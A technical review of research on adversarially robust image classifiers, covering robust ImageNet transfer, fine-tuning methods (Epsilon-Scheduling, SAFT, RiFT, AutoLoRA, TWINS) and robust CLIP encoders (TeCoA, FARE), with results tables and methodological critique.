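Adversarially trained models have lower clean accuracy on ImageNet. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found that a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 75.8% with ordinary training to 62.8% with adversarial training at an ℓ2 budget of 3. Spread evenly over the image, that budget changes each pixel value by about two levels out of 255. Earlier work had found that models with higher ImageNet accuracy transfer better, which suggested that adversarially trained models would do worse on new tasks.

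Salman and colleagues tested whether an adversarially trained starting model helps on 12 datasets, using linear probing and full fine-tuning on clean images. They tried four ResNet architectures and adversarial training with perturbation budgets from 0.01 to 5. The table compares the best robust model with the best ordinary one, with results averaged over ten runs. DTD contains textures and SUN397 contains scenes.

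| Dataset | LP, ordinary (%) | LP, robust (%) | FT, ordinary (%) | FT, robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 38.52 | 44.24 | 86.19 | 86.26 |
| Birdsnap | 48.40 | 50.75 | 75.90 | 76.41 |
| CIFAR-10 | 81.29 | 95.50 | 97.72 | 98.70 |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.08 | 81.16 | 86.20 | 89.22 |
| Caltech-101 | 90.01 | 92.54 | 94.85 | 95.67 |
| Caltech-256 | 82.87 | 85.16 | 86.54 | 87.92 |
| Cars | 44.54 | 51.35 | 91.37 | 91.37 |
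| DTD | 70.32 | 70.38 | 76.11 | 77.05 |
| Flowers | 91.83 | 92.05 | 97.13 | 96.94 |
| Food | 65.73 | 69.32 | 88.61 | 89.10 |
| Pets | 91.92 | 92.08 | 94.43 | 94.36 |
| SUN397 | 56.02 | 58.80 | 63.90 | 64.97 |

With full fine-tuning, the robust models were significantly better on eight datasets and not clearly different on the other four. The gains were much smaller than with linear probing, probably because full fine-tuning can adjust features that don't suit the task.

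The best training budget was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but about a tenth of that or less for most other datasets. Salman and colleagues suggest that this depends on how fine the useful details are. If two categories differ by less than the training budget, adversarial training makes the network ignore the difference. CIFAR images are only 32 pixels wide, so enlarging them for an ImageNet network leaves only coarse differences. To test this, they shrank the other datasets to 32 pixels and enlarged them again. On ordinary Caltech-101 images, a budget of 3 lowered a linearly probed ResNet-50's accuracy from 89.0% to 87.4%. On the shrunken images, it raised accuracy from 56.6% to 78.9%.

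Some of the other gains may have little to do with robustness. With linear probing on CIFAR-10, the widest network scored 79.8% after ordinary training and 89.9% after adversarial training with a budget of 0.01. That budget changes each pixel value by less than a hundredth of a level on average, so the two networks should be almost the same. A network half as wide did not show this jump, which suggests that something was wrong with the widest ordinary model. With ResNet-50 alone, the large gains on CIFAR remain, but the best robust model gained only 0.5 points on Food and 0.1 on SUN397, instead of the 3.6 and 2.8 in the table.

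Even when only the output layer is retrained, the gains from a robust starting model depend on the baseline. Like Salman and colleagues, Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (*Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning*, 2019) retrained only the output layer of ImageNet ResNet-50s on CIFAR-10. They got 90.5% accuracy from an ordinary model and 88.3% from a robust one. Their ordinary model was 11 points more accurate than Salman and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-50. Salman and colleagues let the batch-normalisation statistics change while training the output layer, so their features weren't completely fixed, but it isn't clear whether this explains the gap.

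These experiments don't show that robust pretraining would raise clean accuracy for current models. Salman and colleagues tested only convolutional networks pretrained on ImageNet, while many newer models are transformers pretrained on far more images. In Li and colleagues' experiments, an ordinary ViT-Base pretrained on ImageNet-21K reached about 90% on Caltech-256. In *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023) fully fine-tuned a robust ViT-Base pretrained on the smaller ImageNet and reached 80.0%. The two studies differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of robustness, but the robust model isn't necessarily better for an engineer who only needs clean accuracy.

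### Why frozen features stay robust

Shafahi and colleagues also measured how much adversarial accuracy remains after retraining part of an adversarially trained CIFAR classifier on clean images. They divided the network into 17 blocks and varied how many they retrained, starting from the output. Adversarial accuracy held steady or rose slightly when they retrained only the blocks nearest the output, but it dropped suddenly as they retrained more of the network.

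A short calculation shows why. Suppose that no permitted attack can move an image's features h(x) by more than Δ. The correct category y beats category j by the margin $m_j(x)=(w_y-w_j)^\top h(x)$, where the w's are the output layer's weights. Under attack,

$$m_j(x+\delta)\ge m_j(x)-\|w_y-w_j\|_2\,\Delta$$

Training a new output layer changes the weights and the margin but not Δ, the furthest an attack can move the features. In an invented example, Δ is 0.5, the weight difference has length 2 and the margin is 1.5. The attack can lower the margin by at most 1, so the answer stays correct. Fine-tuning the backbone on clean images might double the margin to 3 but let Δ grow to 2. With the same weight difference, the attack could then lower the margin by up to 4, which is enough to make the answer wrong. The clean loss doesn't penalize the growth in Δ because it is computed only on clean images.

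An adversarially trained ImageNet backbone may keep only part of its robustness when adapted to a new dataset. Shafahi and colleagues' robust ImageNet model had an adversarial accuracy of about 27% on ImageNet at a budget of 5/255. With a new output layer trained on clean CIFAR-10 images, it had an adversarial accuracy of 22.7% on CIFAR-10, compared with 53.1% for the same architecture adversarially trained on that dataset.

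Other work supports the idea that linear probing preserves the level of robustness set by pretraining. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) compared ResNets pretrained in different ways and found that those more vulnerable on ImageNet were usually also more vulnerable after linear probing. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that robustness can transfer to new tasks when the weights stay fixed, although it studies simple artificial data instead of images.

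Freezing the backbone limits clean accuracy, so Shafahi and colleagues also tried training the backbone with a penalty for moving its features away from the robust model's. The table shows their results for a robust CIFAR-100 model adapted to clean CIFAR-10 images, with an attack budget of 8/255.

| Starting model | Penalty strength | Clean accuracy (%) | Adversarial accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
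| Robust | 0.0000001 | 89.07 | 0.61 |
| Robust | 0.0025 | 81.90 | 15.42 |
| Robust | 0.005 | 79.35 | 17.61 |
| Robust | 0.1 | 73.39 | 18.62 |
| Robust | Backbone frozen | 72.05 | 17.70 |
| Ordinary | Backbone frozen | 83.05 | 0.00 |

A penalty of 0.005 gives 7 points more clean accuracy than freezing the backbone, with almost the same adversarial accuracy. The adversarial robustness disappears when the penalty is close to zero.

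### Six methods, with and without attacks

Hua and colleagues compared six ways of adapting robust transformers, each with ordinary and adversarial training: linear probing, full fine-tuning, adapters, LoRA, updating only the bias terms (as in BitFit), and visual prompt tuning, which adds trainable inputs to every layer of a frozen transformer. The starting models had been adversarially trained on ImageNet with perturbations of up to 4/255.

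The table gives clean and adversarial accuracy, in percent, for Swin-B, a transformer that compares patches within local windows. The test attack was 10-step PGD with a budget of 8/255.

| Method | CIFAR-10, ordinary training | CIFAR-10, adversarial training | Caltech-256, ordinary training | Caltech-256, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 98.7 / 0.9 | 93.0 / 59.1 | 87.9 / 0.2 | 77.4 / 49.1 |
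| Adapters | 98.7 / 4.3 | 90.2 / 55.7 | 87.4 / 3.9 | 80.2 / 52.7 |
| LoRA | 98.5 / 13.5 | 90.0 / 56.9 | 87.2 / 1.5 | 77.0 / 50.3 |
| Bias terms | 98.8 / 7.1 | 90.3 / 56.9 | 88.5 / 0.8 | 79.5 / 52.4 |
| Prompt tuning | 98.4 / 14.6 | 90.2 / 57.4 | 86.6 / 11.5 | 79.7 / 53.1 |
| Linear probing | 90.3 / 21.9 | 84.2 / 37.3 | 85.0 / 47.1 | 81.8 / 54.5 |

On Caltech-256, ordinary full fine-tuning removes nearly all of the starting model's robustness, and even updating only the bias terms leaves robust accuracy below 1%. Ordinary linear probing, which runs no attacks during adaptation, keeps robust accuracy at 47.1%. Compared with adversarial full fine-tuning, its robust accuracy is 2 points lower and its clean accuracy is almost 8 points higher.

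On Caltech-256, adversarial linear probing has the highest adversarial accuracy, and the highest clean accuracy of the adversarially trained models, but it is far behind on CIFAR-10. Hua and colleagues attribute this difference to how well the pretrained features fit the task. Ordinary linear probing comes within 3 points of ordinary full fine-tuning on Caltech-256, so the features already suit those images, but it falls more than 8 points short on CIFAR-10.

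This suggests a low-compute check that an engineer can run before any adversarial training. If ordinary probing nearly matches ordinary fine-tuning, adversarial probing may work well. Across five datasets, Hua and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between probing's performance relative to fine-tuning in ordinary training and in adversarial training. But they paired every fine-tuned model with every probed one on the same dataset. Many of their data points therefore share a model, so the evidence is closer to five cases than to the large number of points on their graph.

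Linear probing also loses its lead on Caltech-256 under AutoAttack with a budget of 4/255. It scored 65.7%, slightly below adapters (66.7%) and prompt tuning (66.3%), though still above full fine-tuning (62.6%). The budget used in pretraining also limits linear probing's robustness. On Stanford Dogs, it beat adapters at 4/255 (73.5% vs. 68.5%) but trailed them at 8/255 (30.9% vs. 36.3%).

### Starting from a robust output layer

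Linear probing protects the robust features and fine-tuning can adapt them, so Hua and colleagues combined the two. Their robust linear initialisation, an adversarial version of LP+FT, trains the output layer on attacked images with the backbone frozen, then continues with adversarial fine-tuning. The table gives clean and adversarial accuracy in percent for Swin-B, with adversarial training throughout.

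| Dataset | Linear probing alone | Full fine-tuning, random output layer | Full fine-tuning, robust output layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.2 / 37.3 | 93.0 / 59.1 | 94.2 / 60.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 67.7 / 25.5 | 74.4 / 35.6 | 76.3 / 37.4 |
| Caltech-256 | 81.8 / 54.5 | 77.4 / 49.1 | 83.8 / 55.4 |
| CUB-200 | 69.9 / 24.6 | 70.8 / 31.6 | 74.3 / 32.0 |
| Stanford Dogs | 91.6 / 45.5 | 65.9 / 24.8 | 91.6 / 45.6 |

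Full fine-tuning improved on both measures on every dataset. Averaged over full fine-tuning, adapters, LoRA and bias updates, the method added 3.88 points of clean accuracy and 2.44 points of adversarial accuracy. (One caption in the paper swaps these two figures.)

Much of the average gain comes from Stanford Dogs. Its photographs come from ImageNet, so the starting model had probably already trained on many of the test images. Fine-tuning also added almost nothing on this dataset, since the final scores nearly match those of linear probing alone. Without Stanford Dogs, the average gains fall to 2.3 points in clean accuracy and 0.7 points in adversarial accuracy. On CUB-200, the robust output layer lowered adversarial accuracy by 1.5 to 4.2 points for adapters, LoRA and bias updates.

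Training the output layer on clean images before full fine-tuning is faster than training it adversarially and gives part of the benefit. On Caltech-256, full fine-tuning reached an adversarial accuracy of 49.1% from a random output layer, 52.9% from one trained on clean images and 55.4% from one trained adversarially.

### TWINS and AutoLoRA

Two other methods try to preserve robust features while adversarial training updates the whole backbone. *TWINS* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses the means and variances stored in the robust model's batch-normalisation layers. It runs two copies of the network with shared weights, one using these stored ImageNet statistics and the other computing new ones from each batch. Each copy processes half of the attacked images, so the shared weights have to work with both sets of statistics. After training, only the copy with the new statistics is needed.

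On five datasets, TWINS raised average clean accuracy by 2.18 points and accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.21 points over standard adversarial training. The gains over TRADES were smaller, at 1.46 and 0.69 points. The method depends on batch normalisation, which most vision transformers don't use.

Xu, Zhang and Kankanhalli (2023) found in *AutoLoRa* that the clean and adversarial parts of the loss often pull the backbone's weights in very different directions. Their method sends clean images through an added LoRA branch, so the clean loss updates the branch instead of the backbone. The backbone trains on attacked images and also learns to match the branch's predictions for the clean versions. They discard the branch after training, so the final model is no slower.

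With ResNet-50, AutoLoRA's accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.3 to 3.0 points higher than TWINS's on all six datasets. With ResNet-18, it was also more robust on all six, but its clean accuracy was slightly lower. Xu and colleagues chose each method's checkpoint by its adversarial accuracy on the test images, so these scores may all be somewhat too high. Hua and colleagues' best model scores higher than both methods, but it uses a Swin transformer instead of a ResNet-50, so its higher score doesn't show that their initialisation is better.

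### Fine-tuning the least critical layer

RiFT (robust critical fine-tuning) tries to recover some of the clean accuracy that adversarial training costs. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Adversarial Training via Robust Critical Fine-Tuning*, start by asking how much each layer matters for robustness. If θ is the full set of weights, θᵢ the weights of layer i, and R the loss on attacked images, the layer's criticality is

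$$\max_{\|\Delta\theta_i\|\le 0.1\|\theta_i\|} R(\theta+\Delta\theta_i)-R(\theta)$$

This is the most harm that changing the layer's weights by up to 10% can do. To save time, the researchers create the attacked images once and keep them fixed while searching for the worst change. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the worst change lowered adversarial accuracy by 53 points for one layer and by less than 3 for another.

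RiFT fine-tunes only the least critical layer, using clean images. It then mixes the old and new weights, as WiSE-FT does, and picks the mixture with the highest clean accuracy among those that lose no more than 0.1 points of adversarial accuracy.

Zhu and colleagues report that fine-tuning adversarially trained networks with RiFT raised clean accuracy by about 2 points. The average gains over three networks were 1.2 points on CIFAR-10, 2.0 on CIFAR-100 and 1.9 on Tiny-ImageNet. Accuracy on corrupted images rose by 1.5 to 1.8 points, and adversarial accuracy hardly changed. All three accuracies can therefore hold steady or improve together, at least by small amounts. However, the fine-tuning used the same dataset as the adversarial training, so these results don't show that RiFT would preserve robustness on a new task.

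Choosing the right layer made a modest difference. On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning all of ResNet-18's layers gave about the same clean accuracy as RiFT and lowered adversarial accuracy by 1 point. The gain also varied with the starting model's training method. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, it was 1.6 points after standard adversarial training, 0.3 after TRADES and 2.8 after SCORE, another adversarial training method. Zhu and colleagues chose the fine-tuned weights by test-set accuracy, which may have inflated these gains.

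### Is robust pretraining indispensable?

Robust pretraining improved adversarial robustness in Liu and colleagues' experiments, but their results don't support their claim that it is "indispensable to downstream robustness". After adversarial fine-tuning on Caltech-256, a ResNet-50 had an adversarial accuracy of 48.4% when it started from robustly pretrained weights, 39.9% from standard pretrained weights and 31.8% from random weights.

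Hua and colleagues make a similar claim, with stronger evidence for methods that update few weights. The table gives ViT-Base's adversarial accuracy (%) after adversarial training on the new task. The ordinary and robust starting models were trained on ImageNet, and CLIP on a much larger dataset.

| Method | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, CLIP | CIFAR-10, robust | Caltech-256, ordinary | Caltech-256, CLIP | Caltech-256, robust |
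|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 50.5 | 45.3 | 51.6 | 25.9 | 5.3 | 36.7 |
| LoRA | 47.7 | 41.0 | 56.3 | 1.1 | 4.9 | 45.2 |
| Adapters | 29.1 | 28.5 | 52.6 | 10.9 | 6.6 | 46.5 |
| Linear probing | 0.2 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 48.2 |

Linear probing needs a robust backbone because a new output layer can't make fragile features robust. Full fine-tuning doesn't seem to need one, since starting from a robust model adds only about 1 point on CIFAR-10. Some of the worst results also look like failed training runs. The ordinary model adapted with LoRA had a clean accuracy of only 1% on Caltech-256, so its low adversarial accuracy is weak evidence of what a better training procedure could achieve.

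The benefit of a robust start also depends on the training method. In Xu and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100, it raised adversarial accuracy by 17 points with a TRADES-style loss but only 5.5 with AutoLoRA. On a much smaller dataset of textures, though, the gain with AutoLoRA was almost 18 points. In later work, Ngnawé and colleagues avoided most training failures when starting from ordinary models by raising the attack budget gradually, and *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, which compared 1,440 training configurations, found that convolutional networks with ordinary supervised pretraining on large datasets often did best.

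## What does adversarial training during adaptation gain and cost?

Most public pretrained models aren't robust, so an engineer who wants a robust classifier usually has to add robustness during adaptation. Adversarial fine-tuning can raise adversarial accuracy from almost zero to 40% or more. It often lowers clean accuracy by 10 points or more, and with a poor training schedule the model may learn almost nothing.

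### Large losses at small budgets

Ngnawé and colleagues adversarially fine-tuned six ordinary pretrained models: ViT-Base, Swin-Base, ConvNeXt-Base, ResNet-50, and CLIP versions of ViT and ConvNeXt. The five datasets were Caltech-256, CUB-200, Stanford Dogs, Stanford Cars (196 car models) and FGVC-Aircraft (100 aircraft variants). They trained all six models at perturbation budgets of 4/255 and 8/255, and also trained ViT-Base and Swin-Base at budgets from 1/255 to 9/255.

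The standard method keeps the attack budget fixed throughout training. Even a budget of 1/255 lowered clean accuracy by up to 14% compared with ordinary fine-tuning. At 4/255, the smallest drop was 10%, and in the worst cases clean accuracy ended below 5%. Ngnawé and colleagues call this large loss of clean accuracy suboptimal transfer.

The loss was smallest on Caltech-256, which contains very different kinds of objects, and largest on Aircraft, where the categories look alike. Which dataset is harder also depends on the model. At a perturbation budget of 4/255, Swin-Base had higher clean accuracy on CUB-200 (72%) than on Stanford Dogs (62%), while ViT-Base had lower clean accuracy on CUB-200 (43%) than on Stanford Dogs (56%).

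### Why learning starts late

In ordinary fine-tuning, validation accuracy rises from the first epoch, or pass through the training data. In adversarial fine-tuning with a fixed attack budget, it can stay near chance for much of the run. Ngnawé and colleagues define the start of learning as the point when validation accuracy passes 5%. In 50-epoch runs with an attack budget of 4/255, this happened around epoch 10 on Caltech-256, around epoch 25 on Cars and after epoch 30 on Aircraft.

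Their explanation is that the attack distorts the features the model needs for the new task. The output layer starts from random weights and has to learn from the backbone's features. An ordinary backbone's features change so much under attack that they probably carry little information about the category. Adversarial linear probing of ordinary backbones failed almost completely in Hua and colleagues' tests, which fits this account. Full fine-tuning can repair the backbone, but this takes up epochs that the model needs to learn the task.

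The correlation between the length of the delay and the severity of the final loss was above 90%. Some of this is unavoidable, because a run whose accuracy never exceeds 5% will have both a long delay and a low final accuracy. The correlation also doesn't show that the delay causes the whole loss, and Ngnawé and colleagues leave open whether other factors contribute.

### Epsilon-Scheduling

Their remedy, Epsilon-Scheduling, lets the model learn the task before the attacks begin. The engineer chooses a target budget $\varepsilon_g$ and two epochs, $T_1$ and $T_2$. Training then has three stages:

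1. Before epoch $T_1$, fine-tune all the weights on unaltered images.
2. From $T_1$ to $T_2$, attack every batch and train on the attacked images, raising the budget a little each epoch.
3. From $T_2$ to the end, train on images attacked at the full target budget.

The budget at epoch t is

$$\varepsilon(t)=\begin{cases}0 & t<T_1\\[2pt] \varepsilon_g\,\dfrac{t-T_1}{T_2-T_1} & T_1\le t<T_2\\[2pt] \varepsilon_g & t\ge T_2\end{cases}$$

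Ngnawé and colleagues used $T_1=12$ and $T_2=37$ in runs of 50 epochs. They based both values on the hardest case, Swin-Base on Aircraft, where the model reached most of its clean accuracy by epoch 11 and the average delay under a fixed budget lasted until about epoch 37. With these values and a target of 4/255, the budget at epoch 22 is 10/25 of the target, or 1.6/255.

The schedule should also reduce the computation needed for training. Each attack takes seven steps, and each step requires about as much computation as an ordinary weight update. If the software skips the attack while the budget is zero, each of the first 12 epochs needs an eighth of the computation of a later epoch, which saves about 21% overall. A full run took between 15 minutes and an hour on four H100 processors.

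### Rescued runs and ordinary trade-offs

The table gives clean and adversarial accuracy in percent, averaged over the five datasets. The test attack was 10-step APGD at the same budget as the training target.

| Pretrained model | Fixed, 4/255 | Scheduled, 4/255 | Fixed, 8/255 | Scheduled, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | 37.3 / 16.9 | 71.0 / 22.7 | 15.6 / 5.8 | 63.9 / 11.6 |
| Swin-Base | 56.4 / 32.1 | 79.8 / 39.5 | 35.6 / 14.2 | 72.6 / 22.9 |
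| ConvNeXt-Base | 61.1 / 37.6 | 84.1 / 45.7 | 19.8 / 9.6 | 79.0 / 28.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 37.3 / 17.0 | 67.8 / 20.1 | 22.9 / 8.8 | 55.6 / 10.5 |
| CLIP ViT | 12.7 / 5.7 | 73.8 / 39.1 | 8.6 / 3.1 | 68.6 / 24.9 |
| CLIP ConvNeXt | 24.1 / 14.4 | 80.7 / 49.1 | 14.0 / 7.4 | 76.4 / 32.2 |

Scheduling the budget instead of fixing it raised both averages for every model. The CLIP models gained most, and CLIP ConvNeXt, one of the worst choices under a fixed budget, became the most robust of the six.

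These averages mix two kinds of result, which individual cases at 4/255 show more clearly.

| Model and dataset | Fixed, clean / adversarial (%) | Scheduled, clean / adversarial (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ConvNeXt, Cars | 2.8 / 1.6 | 90.9 / 74.1 |
| Swin-Base, Aircraft | 7.7 / 4.8 | 73.8 / 32.0 |
| Swin-Base, Caltech-256 | 80.0 / 57.2 | 85.4 / 56.4 |
| ConvNeXt-Base, Stanford Dogs | 68.9 / 31.6 | 78.4 / 26.3 |
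| ResNet-50, Caltech-256 | 67.5 / 40.0 | 76.6 / 34.7 |

On Cars and Aircraft, scheduling the budget made training work where a fixed budget had failed. In the other three cases, the fixed budget already worked, and scheduling raised clean accuracy but lowered adversarial accuracy. With scheduling, ResNet-50 on Caltech-256 gained 9 points of clean accuracy and lost 5 points of adversarial accuracy, so it classifies more images correctly than the fixed-budget model unless an attacker alters more than about 63% of them.

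At 4/255, training with a fixed budget gave higher adversarial accuracy than the schedule in 9 of the 30 pairings. In all nine, the fixed budget also reached a clean accuracy of at least 56%, so the schedule seems to help robustness mainly where ordinary adversarial fine-tuning performs poorly. The schedule raised clean accuracy and expected robustness (accuracy averaged over budgets up to the target) in all 30 pairings at both 4/255 and 8/255. At 8/255, it also gave higher adversarial accuracy in 27 pairings according to the paper's table, although the text gives 28.

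Some of the baseline failures might have been avoidable. Ngnawé and colleagues chose the learning rate and weight decay for each fixed-budget model in a 30-minute search, then reused them for the scheduled model. Although this should favor the fixed budget, a short search can't tell good settings from bad ones if learning doesn't start until epoch 25. The failing runs may also vary a lot. For Swin-Base on Cars at 8/255, one table lists a clean accuracy of 13.2% and another lists 6.5%.

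### How sudden can the change be?

Ngnawé and colleagues tried other values of $T_1$ and $T_2$ for Swin-Base on Cars. These results are for a target of 4/255.

| Attacks start ($T_1$) | Full budget from ($T_2$) | Clean (%) | Adversarial (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60.2 | 31.9 |
| 0 | 30 | 78.4 | 44.7 |
| 5 | 25 | 81.1 | 48.6 |
| 12 | 12 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 12 | 30 | 83.0 | 47.3 |
| 12 | 37 | 84.7 | 43.2 |
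| 25 | 50 | 84.3 | 24.8 |

Raising the attack budget gradually matters more than starting without attacks. When the budget jumped straight to its full value at epoch 12, the model lost what it had learned and never recovered. Starting the rise at epoch 0, with no attack-free epochs, gave most of the benefit. If the rise lasts until the end of training, the model spends no time at the full budget, and its adversarial accuracy is lower.

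The default values aren't the best here. Starting the attacks at epoch 5 and reaching the full budget at epoch 25 gave 5.4 points more adversarial accuracy and 3.6 points less clean accuracy than the defaults. An engineer who cares most about attacks near the target budget should probably try raising the attack budget earlier, and should compare the options on validation images.

Ngnawé and colleagues also tried drawing a random perturbation budget for each epoch. This failed on the harder tasks, probably because some large budgets came up early. CLIP ConvNeXt, for example, reached only 8.1% clean accuracy on Cars. An automatic schedule, which starts raising the budget once validation accuracy stops improving, worked nearly as well as the fixed one. For Swin-Base on Cars, it gave 84.2% clean and 38.4% adversarial accuracy.

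Starting from a robust model can still help. On Aircraft, a robust ConvNeXt trained with a fixed budget reached 62.0% adversarial accuracy, compared with 38.0% for the scheduled ordinary ConvNeXt, with almost equal clean accuracy. But on Cars, the scheduled CLIP ConvNeXt beat the robust ConvNeXt on both clean accuracy (90.9% vs. 86.1%) and adversarial accuracy (74.1% vs. 68.4%). CLIP's much larger pretraining dataset may have made up for the model's lack of robustness at the start.

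### Updating the 5% of weights that matter most

Updating every weight during adversarial training takes a lot of memory. LoRA uses less memory but tends to produce less robust models. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* proposes SAFT, which updates a small selection of the original weights.

SAFT first runs one epoch of adversarial training to measure how strongly the attacked images push on each weight. The score for weight $\theta_i$ is the average size of its gradient:

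$$s_i=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,\left|\nabla_{\theta_i}L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\right|\,\right]$$

It then selects the 5% of weights with the highest scores, freezes the rest at their pretrained values, and trains adversarially as usual. In transformers it considers only the weight matrices of the attention and feed-forward layers, so it selects 3.6% of all weights in ViT-Base.

This can work because a few weights account for most of the gradient. In ViT-Base on CIFAR-10, the top 5% of weights accounted for 67.7% of the total, compared with 43.2% in a ResNet-50, which is a convolutional network.

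The table gives clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack, in percent, for ViT-Base at a budget of 8/255.

| Training | Weights updated (%) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | – | 96.3 / 0.0 | 86.1 / 0.0 | 80.9 / 0.0 |
| Adversarial, all weights | 100 | 85.0 / 41.2 | 64.1 / 22.6 | 58.8 / 14.9 |
| Adversarial, LoRA | 5.5 | 79.5 / 38.6 | 60.8 / 19.8 | 55.5 / 4.9 |
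| Adversarial, SAFT | 3.6 | 82.6 / 41.6 | 62.6 / 21.8 | 54.4 / 14.3 |

SAFT's accuracy under AutoAttack is within a point of full adversarial training's on all three datasets, but its clean accuracy is 1.5 to 4.4 points lower. Both methods greatly reduce clean accuracy. On Tiny-ImageNet, full adversarial training lowered it by 22 points while raising accuracy under attack by 15 points. Corruption accuracy also fell. On CIFAR-10-C, it dropped from 86.8% to 76.2% with full adversarial training and to 74.0% with SAFT, roughly in line with the drop in clean accuracy.

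On two other networks, ViT-Small and Swin-Base, SAFT trails full training by more than is stated in the paper's text. The stated gaps are about 1% in robustness and 2.5% in clean accuracy. In the paper's results table, SAFT trails by 2.1 points on ViT-Small and 2.7 on Swin-Base under AutoAttack, and by almost 5 points in clean accuracy on each.

The choice of loss can matter more than the choice of which weights to train. On CIFAR-10, full training with MART, a loss that emphasizes misclassified examples, raised accuracy under AutoAttack to 44.7% but lowered clean accuracy to 75.9%. With the TRADES loss, SAFT reached 87.0% clean accuracy and 41.0% under AutoAttack, slightly better on clean images and slightly worse under attack than full training with TRADES.

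Zeroing the selected weights in a fully trained model cut its accuracy under PGD attack from 43.6% to 3.7%, while zeroing a random 5% of weights cut it only to 39.5%. Zeroing the selected weights also cut clean accuracy from 85.0% to 29.8%, so they matter for clean accuracy as well as robustness.

A second test is harder to interpret. Training the 5% of weights with the largest gradients on clean images gave only 54.3% clean accuracy and 25.4% under PGD. Almost a third of those weights, or about 1.5% of all the weights SAFT considered, were also in SAFT's selection. Yet SAFT reached 81.5% and 43.7% when it updated only its top 1%. The shared weights may not have included the most important ones, or the learning rate, which was the same for both, may have suited the clean-gradient selection badly. A badly suited learning rate may also explain LoRA's collapse on Tiny-ImageNet, since the paper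 lists a single rate for all methods.

SAFT uses less memory than full training or LoRA, but it is no faster than full training because it still calculates every gradient before discarding most of them. On one RTX 4090 graphics card, peak memory was 5.6 GiB with SAFT, 6.6 GiB with full training and 6.1 GiB with LoRA. Forty epochs would take about 4.8 hours with SAFT or full training and 7.1 hours with LoRA. SAFT also needs a selection epoch, which adds about seven minutes.

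### Making CLIP robust without choosing the categories

The methods above produce a classifier for one fixed list of categories. CLIP can also work as a zero-shot classifier, which sorts images into categories it gets as text, with no training on those categories. It has an image encoder φ and a text encoder ψ, which turn images and phrases into lists of numbers called embeddings. For each category k, the engineer writes a phrase $t_k$ such as "a photo of a sparrow", and CLIP chooses the one whose embedding points in the direction closest to the image's:

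$$\arg\max_k\;\cos\left(\phi(x),\psi(t_k)\right)$$

The text embeddings replace the output layer. Adversarial fine-tuning changes only the image encoder, in the hope that one round will protect the classifier for every list of categories it is later given.

TeCoA does this with labels. It attacks ImageNet photographs and trains the encoder to match each one to the phrase for its correct category, using the cross-entropy loss. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) points out two weaknesses. The loss uses only the phrases for ImageNet's categories, so the encoder may get worse at distinguishing other categories. The loss also compares embeddings by their cosine, which ignores their length, so training can change the lengths arbitrarily. This harms systems that use the whole embedding, such as LLaVA, a language model that answers questions about images.

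Their alternative, FARE, uses no labels or text. It trains the new encoder to give an attacked image the same embedding that the original encoder $\phi_0$ gives the clean one:

$$L_{\text{FARE}}(\phi,x)=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\left\|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi_0(x)\right\|_2^2$$

Making no change is one of the attacker's options, so a low loss also keeps the embeddings of clean images close to the originals. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that this protects the classifier's answers. For any phrase t, and for clean and attacked images alike,

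$$\left|\cos(\phi(x+\delta),\psi(t))-\cos(\phi_0(x),\psi(t))\right|\le\frac{2\,\|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi_0(x)\|_2}{\|\phi_0(x)\|_2}$$

The result is stated for clean images, but the proof works for any pair of embeddings. Suppose the original embedding has length 10 and the new one stays within 0.25 of it under every permitted attack. Each cosine then changes by at most 0.05. If the original CLIP's cosine for the correct category exceeded every other category's by more than 0.10, the new encoder also chooses the correct category under every permitted attack.

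### TeCoA and FARE compared

Schlarmann and colleagues used both methods to train CLIP's ViT-L/14 on ImageNet, then tested the resulting models on ImageNet and 13 other datasets. They measured adversarial robustness with the two APGD attacks from AutoAttack. All figures are accuracies in percent.

| Encoder (training budget) | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 2/255 | ImageNet, 4/255 | Other datasets, clean | Other datasets, 2/255 | Other datasets, 4/255 |
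|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA (2/255) | 80.2 | 62.3 | 37.3 | 60.0 | 43.6 | 27.0 |
| FARE (2/255) | 74.2 | 46.1 | 16.6 | 67.0 | 43.1 | 20.5 |
| TeCoA (4/255) | 75.2 | 60.6 | 44.3 | 54.2 | 42.3 | 31.9 |
| FARE (4/255) | 70.4 | 52.4 | 33.3 | 61.1 | 45.9 | 32.4 |

On ImageNet, TeCoA is better than FARE on every measure. It also beats the original CLIP on clean images, because it was trained on ImageNet's labels and CLIP wasn't. Testing only on ImageNet would therefore suggest that TeCoA gains robustness without losing clean accuracy. On the other datasets, TeCoA trained at 2/255 loses 13 points of clean accuracy and FARE loses 6, while their accuracy under attack at 2/255 is almost the same.

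FARE's half-point lead at 4/255 comes from a single dataset, PCAM. Without it, both methods average about 31%. PCAM has two categories of tissue image, and the FARE encoder scores about 50% on it with or without an attack, no better than a classifier that always gives the same answer.

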